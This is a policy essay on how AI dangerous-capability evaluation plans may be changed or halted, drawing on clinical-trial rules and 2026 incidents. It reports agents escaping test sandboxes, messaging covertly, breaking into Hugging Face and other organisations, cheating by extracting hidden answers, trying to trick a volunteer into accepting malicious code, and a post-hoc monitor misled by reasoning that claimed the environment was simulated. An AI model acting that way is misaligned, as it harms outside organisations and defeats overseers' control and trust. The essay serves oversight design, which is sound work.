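| Testers stop attempting a task once the model has solved it | Notice | The score stays the same, but the reviewer loses the success rate for each task |
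| Testers repair or remove three faulty tasks | Approval, or notice if those tasks cannot affect the verdict | The repair matters only when the score is close to the threshold |
| The developer supplies a later checkpoint from the same training run | Approval, unless the plan sets limits for such updates | The later version may be more capable |
| The developer supplies a newly trained model | New plan | The reviewer agreed to test a different model |
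| Testers leave on safeguards that the plan told them to switch off | Approval | A refusal can look like inability |
| Testers give the model internet access | Approval | The model could attack outside systems or look up answers |
| An AI grader replaces the human graders | Approval | Borderline answers may get different marks |
| The test starts three days late, still well before the release decision | Notice | The reviewer may want to observe it |
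| An equally trained tester replaces a colleague | Notice | The reviewer needs to know whom to ask |
| Testers correct a typing error on the plan's title page | Record | Neither the test nor the decision depends on it |

The decision threshold in an AI evaluation plan corresponds to a trial's stopping rules, which determine when dosing must end. Under *Clinical trials for medicines*, a British sponsor needs a full review to change those rules, even if no patient has come close to meeting them.

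A typing error matters more in a task's instructions, because the model reads them. METR (2026), reporting on its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, suggests that the exact wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Testers should therefore send a notice when they correct such an error, and ask for approval if the correction changes what the task requires.

For the same test, OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual restrictions. Testing the final version measures what an ordinary user can get from the model, while testing without safeguards measures what somebody could get after finding a way around them. A developer that agreed to a test without safeguards and then switched to the final version could report a much lower score for the same underlying ability.

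How much the choice of grader matters depends on the answers being marked. If each task has one correct number, two competent graders will agree, so replacing one with the other needs only a notice. Proofs are harder to mark consistently. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in which experts marked proofs written by AI. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, but some answers were borderline, so the final scores depended slightly on luck.

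The exception for checkpoints has a precedent in METR's work on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and run on their own. It judged that the new model was such an improvement, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture, training incentives or available means of action. METR still measured the new model's ability rather than relying on the earlier finding alone. A plan could turn the same conditions into written limits, so that testers can accept a later checkpoint without asking but must ask about one trained in a new way.

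### Cutting attempts to save computing power

Suppose a plan gives a model ten attempts at each of 40 computer-intrusion tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and the developer must add safeguards before release if the model solves ten tasks or more. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, independently of the others.

The chance that all ten attempts at a task fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The model therefore has a probability of about 0.40 of solving each task, and solves about 16 of the 40 tasks on average. It reaches the threshold in about 98% of tests.

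To save computing power, somebody proposes making one attempt per task, which would cut the total from 400 attempts to 40. The model would then solve two tasks on average (40 × 0.05), and its chance of solving at least ten would be about 1 in 50,000. The developer could release the model without the safeguards, although it would be as dangerous as before.

A smaller cut can still change the verdict. With six attempts at each task, the model solves 40 × (1 − 0.95⁶), or about 10.6 tasks, on average, which is above the threshold. But the score varies from test to test, and the model falls short in about 36% of tests, compared with 2% under the original plan. The reviewer should therefore check how often the verdict would change, as well as whether the average stays above the threshold.

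Lowering the threshold to match doesn't solve the problem. A model that solves ten tasks on average with ten attempts at each would solve about one with a single attempt at each, so the matching threshold would be one. A much weaker model, whose attempts succeed with probability 0.01, solves about four tasks with ten attempts at each. With one attempt per task, it would reach the new threshold in a third of tests by solving one task through luck.

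Cutting the number of attempts per task does no harm if success doesn't depend on luck. A model that solves the same 12 tasks at every attempt and never solves the others scores 12 under either plan. But nobody knows beforehand whether they are testing such a model, so the testers should ask for approval. The number of attempts also represents how many times an attacker can try. A test with one attempt per task represents a criminal who gives up after one failed intrusion, although a real criminal can try again.

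If the testers stop attempting a task once the model has solved it, they need about eight attempts per task on average, or 321 in total, which is a fifth fewer. This change doesn't affect the number of solved tasks, so the testers only need to send a notice.

### Repairing faulty tasks

Suppose the testers run the original plan and discover that three of the 40 tasks are faulty, perhaps because the software rejects correct answers. Whether fixing these tasks could change the evaluation's conclusion depends on how many of the 37 sound tasks the model solved.

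| Sound tasks solved | Can the three tasks change the verdict? |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | No, the model has already reached the threshold |
| 7, 8 or 9 | Yes |
| 6 or fewer | No, the model can solve nine tasks at most |

If the threshold is *T* tasks and *f* tasks are faulty, repairing them can affect whether the model reaches the threshold only if it solved between *T* − *f* and *T* − 1 of the sound tasks. Outside that range, the testers can send the reviewer the calculation and carry on.

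When a score is close enough to the threshold that the broken tasks could change the outcome, the testers should get the reviewer's approval to repair them. Removing the tasks instead can also affect the outcome. Suppose the threshold is ten, three tasks are broken, and the model solved eight of the others. It could reach ten after a repair, but if the testers remove the broken tasks and leave the threshold at ten, its score stays at eight and the developer avoids the safeguards. Before the first run, the testers can't know whether the score will be close, so they have to ask for approval then too, although the reviewer should be able to answer quickly because there is no score yet to consider.

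Epoch AI had to make a far larger repair to its benchmark *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in 2026. On 11 May it announced on the benchmark's page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It held back corrected scores until people had checked the problems thoroughly. On 12 June it released a second version, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, which together made up 42% of the original 350. It kept the first version available.

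According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the ranking of the models stayed similar, but scores rose for all of them, so anyone who used the old set only to compare two models was probably not misled. Errors in the set matter much more when a plan uses a fixed threshold. In Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50. In the worst case, where every one of those errors caused the software to reject correct answers, a perfect model would have scored 62%, and a plan that required safeguards at 70% could never have triggered them. A repair on this scale therefore needs approval and probably a new threshold.

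Epoch told its users about the errors a month before it gave them corrected scores, so they could stop relying on the old ones. Under an evaluation plan, testers who find a fault should likewise notify the reviewer at once and ask for approval of the repair when it is ready.

### One set of answers, three results

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR measures a model's **time horizon**, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

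| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

If a plan had required safeguards at 50 hours, the model would have needed them under the other two rules but not under the standard one. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

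A developer that could choose the scoring rule after such a test could determine the test's outcome. The European Commission classes a new way of measuring a trial's primary endpoint as a substantial change, and a new scoring rule should be classed the same way.

Fixing the rule in advance would not have been enough here. METR followed its standard rule but did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. An evaluation plan should also specify what happens if the test produces no usable result. It could require a second test when the model cheats in more than a tenth of its attempts. Otherwise the developer will decide what other evidence counts just when it most wants to release the model.

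### One model, two harnesses

The choice of harness made a similar difference in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a player must work out the rules and the aim without instructions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, using features designed by the model's developer.

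ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

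The full results also show why testers can't classify a change by its type alone. Lowering the reasoning effort from maximum to low cut Astra's score from 62.7% to 17.5% in the Standard harness, but only from 98.6% to 98.0% in the Provider Adapter. With a threshold of 50%, this change would reverse the verdict only in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize does not call either score wrong, because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with its developer's own features. The Provider Adapter score is usually more relevant to a test of dangerous abilities, since criminals will use the best settings they can get. A plan that specifies the Standard harness might therefore be worth changing, but the reviewer would have to approve the change and reconsider the threshold.

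ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. The labels are necessary because, as TNW reports, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, still a large improvement over Sol. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels, but the quotation omits that this happened in the Provider Adapter.

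Spending limits need the same care, because more computing power can raise a score. ARC Prize's testing policy limits the cost of any single run on its semi-private games to $10,000. The Astra scores that ARC Prize lists cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. If an evaluation plan contained that cap, exceeding it would need approval, even though a larger budget makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

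### Changes proposed after the results are known

The Provider Adapter resembles a change that OpenAI had argued for in July, after seeing a bad result. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says its researchers were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished much longer games. They examined its attempts and traced the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. After they fixed both problems, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

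OpenAI had a good reason for the change that did not depend on the result. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and its own products use the same settings. But OpenAI looked for a fault because the score was low. If the harness had inflated the score, the researchers might never have examined it. Even a series of honest repairs can therefore push scores in the direction a developer prefers.

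In a safety test, a developer usually prefers a low score, because a model that seems too weak to break into computers needs no extra safeguards. Nobody at the company then has much reason to check whether the harness was discarding the model's reasoning. The greater danger may therefore be that nobody proposes a needed repair. An evaluation plan should require the testers to investigate surprisingly low scores as carefully as high ones, and to give the reviewer the records of failed attempts.

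Checking only some tasks for faults can also reverse a verdict. Suppose the model in the worked example solves 12 of the 40 tasks, and the developer inspects only those 12. The developer finds that the answers to three had leaked onto the internet and removes those tasks, so the score falls to nine, below the threshold. Each removal is justified, but the 28 unsolved tasks may contain faults too. If seven of them wrongly rejected correct answers, and the model solved 40% of those after they were repaired, it would gain about three tasks and be back at 12. The fair method is to check all 40 tasks, preferably with inspectors who don't know which ones the model solved. Epoch's review, which covered its whole set of problems, comes closer to this.

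Designing a new harness after studying the tasks creates a further risk. The Decoder describes an experiment with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained its designers' solution to one game, so the first score revealed little about the model. OpenAI's two settings are less suspect because they were general, and ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same kind in Astra on non-public games. A reviewer asked to accept a new harness should want results on tasks its designers have not seen.

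Developers should still be able to change the plan after the first results, but the reviewer can ask for the reason in writing and check whether it would also hold if the score had been on the other side of the threshold. "The software cut off long answers" would hold either way, while "the tasks turned out to be unrealistic" may not, if the developer found them realistic until the model solved them. The developer should then publish the scores from before and after the change, unlike trial sponsors who quietly switch outcomes.

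The more cautious verdict should apply until the reviewer has decided, so the developer keeps or adds safeguards if either the original or the repaired test requires them. This delays the developer somewhat after a false alarm, but gives it a reason to explain the repair quickly.

The plan should also limit how many repairs a developer can submit. ARC Prize warns companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool or to expect to improve repeatedly based on its feedback. A plan could, for example, allow one repaired run and require new tasks for any further run.

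### Small changes that add up

Suppose the testers in the worked example make three small changes to save resources. They reduce the attempts at each task from ten to eight, remove four slow tasks, and shorten the time limit, which lowers each attempt's probability of success from 0.05 to 0.04.

| Version of the plan | Average number of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 16.1 |
| Eight attempts instead of ten | 13.5 |
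| 36 tasks instead of 40 | 14.4 |
| Shorter time limit | 13.4 |
| All three changes | 10.0 |

Each change alone leaves the average well above the threshold of ten, but together they reduce the model's chance of reaching it from about 98% to slightly over 50%. If different testers propose the changes in different weeks, the combined effect may go unnoticed.

Keeping a running list of changes helps, like the overview of non-substantial changes that DMP, the Norwegian medicines agency, requires in a sponsor's cover letter. The list should start from the first agreed plan rather than the last approval, as with repeated extensions of a trial.

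A list of changes does not show their combined effect, but the testers can measure it by running an older model under both the first plan and the current one. If the model solves 16 tasks under the first plan and 10 under the current one, the test has become easier to pass, however the testers judged each change on its own. The older model should be neither too strong nor too weak, because one that solves nearly every task or almost none under both plans would not show a difference. Medicine has no equivalent check, because investigators cannot put the same patients through the same trial twice.

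The reviewer should see a comparison of the original and current plans before the release decision, even if each change so far needed only a notice or a record. If the two plans give clearly different scores, the combined change needs approval. If they no longer test the same ability, the developer and the reviewer should start again with a new plan.

### Keeping pace with releases

The main objection to this rule is that there are too few reviewers to approve changes as fast as developers release models. If approval causes long delays, the developer will ignore the rule or stop inviting the reviewer.

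Better plans can remove much of this work. Testers know that software will crash, answers will leak and developers will supply new checkpoints, so they can write down beforehand how they will handle each case. For instance, they can keep ten spare tasks and draw replacements at random when answers appear online. The reviewer then approves the method once. The remaining small changes need only a notice or a record, so the developer does not have to wait.

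The reviewer can accept a short deadline for changes that need approval, as the British medicines authority does for Route B. AI tests often take hours instead of months, so two working days might be enough to review a clearly described change. Four such changes, one after the other, would take at most eight of the 30 working days in a six-week release cycle. Two days is only a guess, and a reviewer who has to rerun part of the test would need longer.

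The testers also don't always have to stop while they wait for the reviewer's decision. A dose given to a patient can't be undone, but testers can run the old and new versions of a test side by side and let the reviewer decide afterwards which score counts. They should send the reviewer their reasons for the change before they see the new score. This works only for changes that affect the evidence and not safety. If a change gives the model internet access, the risk begins with the first run, so the testers have to wait for the reviewer's decision before running the new version.

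Conditional approval is another way to save time. *Clinical trials for medicines* describes cases in which a British sponsor may make a change first and meet a condition later. If the sponsor misses the deadline, the approval is no longer valid and the sponsor has to reverse the change. A reviewer could accept an AI grader on the condition that people re-mark 50 of the answers it graded within a week, and return to human grading if their marks differ from the AI's too often. The deadline would have to fall before the release, since a developer can't easily take back a model that people have downloaded.

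If the reviewer misses a deadline, the developer should be free to continue if it publishes both scores and states that nobody outside the company has reviewed the change. This is less protective than requiring the developer to wait, but a voluntary reviewer could not enforce a wait.

Publication is a remedy only if the reviewer can check what the developer publishes and contradict it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An agreement on changes should give the reviewer the right to publish the list of changes and the scores before and after each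 one.

The objection is strongest when testers have to replace most of a test for every new model. Prespecified changes and short deadlines then help little, because hardly any of the plan the reviewer agreed to is left. It is more honest to agree on a new, shorter plan for each release. Running some of the old tasks as well keeps the scores comparable.

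## Urgent measures during an AI evaluation

If an AI test starts to endanger people or computer systems outside it, the testers should stop it at once and tell the reviewer afterwards, as a sponsor does when trial participants are in danger. In an AI evaluation, an **urgent measure** would be a step the testers or the developer take without the reviewer's prior agreement to reduce an immediate risk that the test creates. Like the sorting rule in the previous section, this definition is a proposal based on an analogy with clinical trials.

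Stopping the runs is the clearest example of an urgent measure. Testers can also close network access, cancel passwords that the model has obtained, or withdraw the model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ended all runs of a computer-intrusion test, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

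As under the American hazard exception for trials, the risk only has to look real when the testers act.

### Steps that never qualify

Changing the decision threshold, dropping a test or releasing a model early can never be an urgent measure, because none of these makes a running test less dangerous. Suppose a model that is supposed to attack a simulated company attacks a real one. The attack continues whether the developer raises the threshold from ten solved tasks to twelve or lowers it to eight. The developer also does not need to lower the threshold to add safeguards, because it can add them without changing the plan.

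An urgent need to stop a test does not justify dropping it from the evaluation plan without asking the reviewer. Once the runs have stopped, the danger is over, so the testers have time to ask whether the release decision still needs the result.

When a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, the developer can report the flaw without releasing the model. This weakens the best argument for an urgent release, which is that the model has found such a flaw and could help defenders find more. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was disclosing two previously unknown flaws, which the model had found during a test, to the software's maintainers.

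A simple check is whether the step would still make sense if nobody used the test's results. For example, closing an internet connection would still make sense, but moving a threshold would not.

Switching the usual safeguards back on is a harder case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. Switching to that setup during a dangerous test reduces the risk immediately, so it qualifies as an urgent measure. It also changes what the test measures, so testers can't combine scores from before and after the switch.

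### The halts of July 2026

In May and June, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, although they were supposed to work separately and offline. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared software service, and the security team closed the gap it knew of and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass their test. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the runs.

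OpenAI then went further, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The immediate pause resembles an urgent measure, although it covered more than tests. Holding a large training run for weeks is ordinary caution and leaves plenty of time to consult a reviewer.

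OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did because the test machines were misconfigured.

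AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, including an attempt to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its staff stopped everything within about an hour of the alert on 28 July.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
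|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known unauthorised access or action | 26 May | January | 25 July |
| Testers start stopping runs | 19 July | 23 July | 28 July |
| Seven days later | 26 July | 30 July | 4 August |
| Notice to others | Hugging Face, by 21 July | Irregular and the three organisations, 27 July | OpenAI, 3 August; GitHub, before publication |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |

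All three went public within seven days of beginning to halt their tests, so they would have met a deadline like the one for urgent safety measures in EU trials. Anthropic had trouble reaching one of the three organisations at first, but has since notified everyone affected.

The long delays came before the tests stopped. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the first unintended internet access and the July halt. Anthropic's January incident was not among the three it announced. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic explains that its first search missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while preparing material for METR. It then expanded the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no further cases as serious. A seven-day deadline that starts at the halt does not help an affected organisation while the intrusion remains unnoticed.

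### Whom to tell

Those harmed should be told about the incident before the public is, because they may need to change passwords or close a security gap before other attackers learn of it. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts in July to protect the affected organisations. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, the code-hosting site its agents had used, and worked with the site to remove what the agents had left there.

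In August OpenAI voluntarily told the US administration that it planned to delay Astra, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Officials can use that information, but it would not help a company whose passwords an agent had taken.

OpenAI did not tell the public at the time about another episode, in which its agents used a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts there and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had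 stayed quiet for weeks.

On 9 September Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to list, within 15 days, every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. If OpenAI had notified a reviewer after each incident, that list would already have existed.

### Deadlines in the EU Code of Practice

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Compared with the seven-day limit for trials, the initial deadline is shorter for the most serious incidents and about twice as long for the least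 serious.

The Code's deadlines apply even if a developer only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, so the developer can't postpone its first report until it has proved what happened. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives a serious disruption to critical infrastructure as an example of such harm.

A duty based on harm may still not cover a near miss like AISI's. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use a wider definition of an incident that includes events that could have caused harm. That definition suits tests better, because a volunteer who spots malicious code in time prevents the harm but doesn't make the test any safer. AISI also could not sign the Code, because it is a testing body and not a developer.

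The reports go to authorities, so a separate agreement has to cover notifying the reviewer and the people harmed. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this reporting to the EU's AI Office from the AI Act's rules on incidents with high-risk systems.

Reporting also depends on someone monitoring the test. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called for changes to SB 53, California's frontier AI law, that would require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.

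### What to agree before the test

An evaluation plan should define a trigger for stopping the test that testers can observe without relying on the model's own account, such as traffic to an address that is not on a permitted list. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed its most worrying incident. The reasoning contained repeated claims that the model's surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. If a test needs internet access, as AISI's did, the permitted list has to cover actions as well as addresses. It might allow an agent to download tools but not to open accounts or write to strangers.

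The trigger should also leave little room for debate. In a letter to OpenAI, US congressman Casar pointed out that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let evaluations continue both times. Under a written rule, somebody would have had to justify continuing.

Anyone on duty should be able to stop a run, including an outside tester who has not reached the developer. The OpenAI leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of what another team had seen in May, so waiting for someone who knew all the facts could have taken weeks. OpenAI now expects the staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so needlessly stopping a run would usually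 waste about a day of computing.

The model also needs a way to stop. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Testers could give the model a command that ends the attempt and marks the task as unfinished.

Seven days is too long for the first notice. If OpenAI had counted seven days from its repairs on 5 July, the notice would have been due on 12 July, a day after its agents started running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. News also spreads slowly between companies that use the same tester. OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models had been involved in a similar incident, six days after Anthropic stopped its own tests (OpenAI, 2026). AISI also took six days to tell OpenAI about its model. A plan could require a short message to the reviewer and anyone affected within 24 hours,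 and a written account within seven days. The British rules for trials set the same two deadlines.

The short message only needs to list which runs have stopped, which models they used and whose systems may be affected. The written account should separate what happened from why it happened, because the explanation is likely to change. In July, for example, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and concluded that their reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless. As with any other change to the plan, the account should also include the scores the testers had already seen.

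Testers must save the logs before they repair anything. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that evidence of how an incident developed is often scattered and easily overwritten. At OpenAI, rebuilding the shared service also wiped the agents' messages.

If an urgent measure leads to a lasting change to the test, the evaluators need to apply to the reviewer afterwards. AISI is now tightening its control of internet access, which is sensible, but a model that can't download tools may solve fewer tasks. If a plan's threshold was set for models with open access, the reviewer has to decide whether that threshold is still appropriate.

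The plan should set stricter conditions for restarting an evaluation than for stopping it. OpenAI's repair in July removed the weaknesses its security team knew about, but the agents had found another way out by the day the rebuilt service was ready. Testers should therefore have to explain the cause and try to defeat the repair before they run the test again. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a method in which outside testers ask the model to break out of the test environment under close supervision, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Anthropic has resumed outside cyber evaluations on these terms.

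A restart may also require new tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing access to an internal model after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI used those failures to build new evaluations.

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents often try forbidden methods when no permitted one works. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face breach, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. But testers shouldn't delete every task that no model has solved, because some may be solvable but very hard, and those would be the first to reveal a new ability. Removing unsolved tasks would need the reviewer's approval.

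The reviewer, rather than the developer, should normally approve the restart, because the developer has a release to prepare. This doesn't work when the reviewer ran the test that went wrong. AISI intends to have METR review its incident, and an evaluation plan could name a second body like this in advance.

### What a stopped test can prove

An unfinished test can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. In the previous section's example, the developer must add safeguards if a model solves at least ten of 40 tasks. If the model has properly solved ten when the testers stop, the developer must still add safeguards, because the remaining tasks could not lower its score. If it has solved seven of the first 20, its final score could be anything from seven to 27.

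The model in that example reaches the threshold in about 98% of full tests, but halfway through, after 20 tasks, it will have solved fewer than ten about 75% of the time. If that counted as a pass, the developer could usually clear the model by stopping there.

Doubling the score from a half-finished evaluation would work much better if the completed tasks were a random half, because this model would then reach the threshold about 95% of the time. But a stop is most likely to interrupt the longest runs, and a persistent model might still have succeeded in those. Counting them as failures would understate the model's ability.

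Counting an unfinished test as a pass would also reward the wrong behaviour. The more readily a model attacks outside systems, the sooner the testers have to stop, and the fewer tasks it can solve before then. A developer watching the scores could find a reason to stop the test when the model had solved nine tasks.

A model that breaks into a well-defended company through previously unknown flaws has demonstrated a dangerous ability, whatever its score on the assigned tasks. The reviewer should be able to treat the incident as a reason for safeguards without waiting for a rerun of the evaluation.

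Testers can keep results from before the evaluation was stopped if the runs were complete and the logs show that the model had no outside help. They have to check results back to the day the fault began, which may be long before they noticed it. At OpenAI, that means examining results from the affected systems since the agents' first message on 12 May. In the test behind the Hugging Face breach, many agents had obtained correct answers by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring software did not check how agents found their answers. Testers need to repeat such runs because the scores do not measure what each agent could do alone.

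Deleting the ten runs with unsanctioned actions and keeping the rest would also distort AISI's results. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI would lose 21% of its 43 runs with Mythos 5 but only 3% of its 35 with Sol, and the lost runs may be the ones in which the model tried hardest. Some of the remaining runs are doubtful too. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, so the testers can learn little about its ability from a failure there. Agents also reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, so the testers can't treat those runs as independent.

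Some tasks may be unusable even after the repair. During the Hugging Face breach, agents copied private test material into a public dataset, where other models could find it. The testers would have to replace any task whose answer had leaked.

The testers will probably tighten the network controls before rerunning the unfinished tasks, so the new results may not be comparable with the earlier ones. They can check by repeating some of the completed tasks under the new controls. If the scores differ clearly, they should rerun the whole test.

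All this takes time, and a developer may not want to postpone a release because somebody else's configuration error interrupted a test. If the plan requires only added safeguards for models that reach the threshold, the developer can treat the model as though it had reached the threshold, add the safeguards and release it. If the plan forbids releasing such models, the developer has to wait for a complete result.
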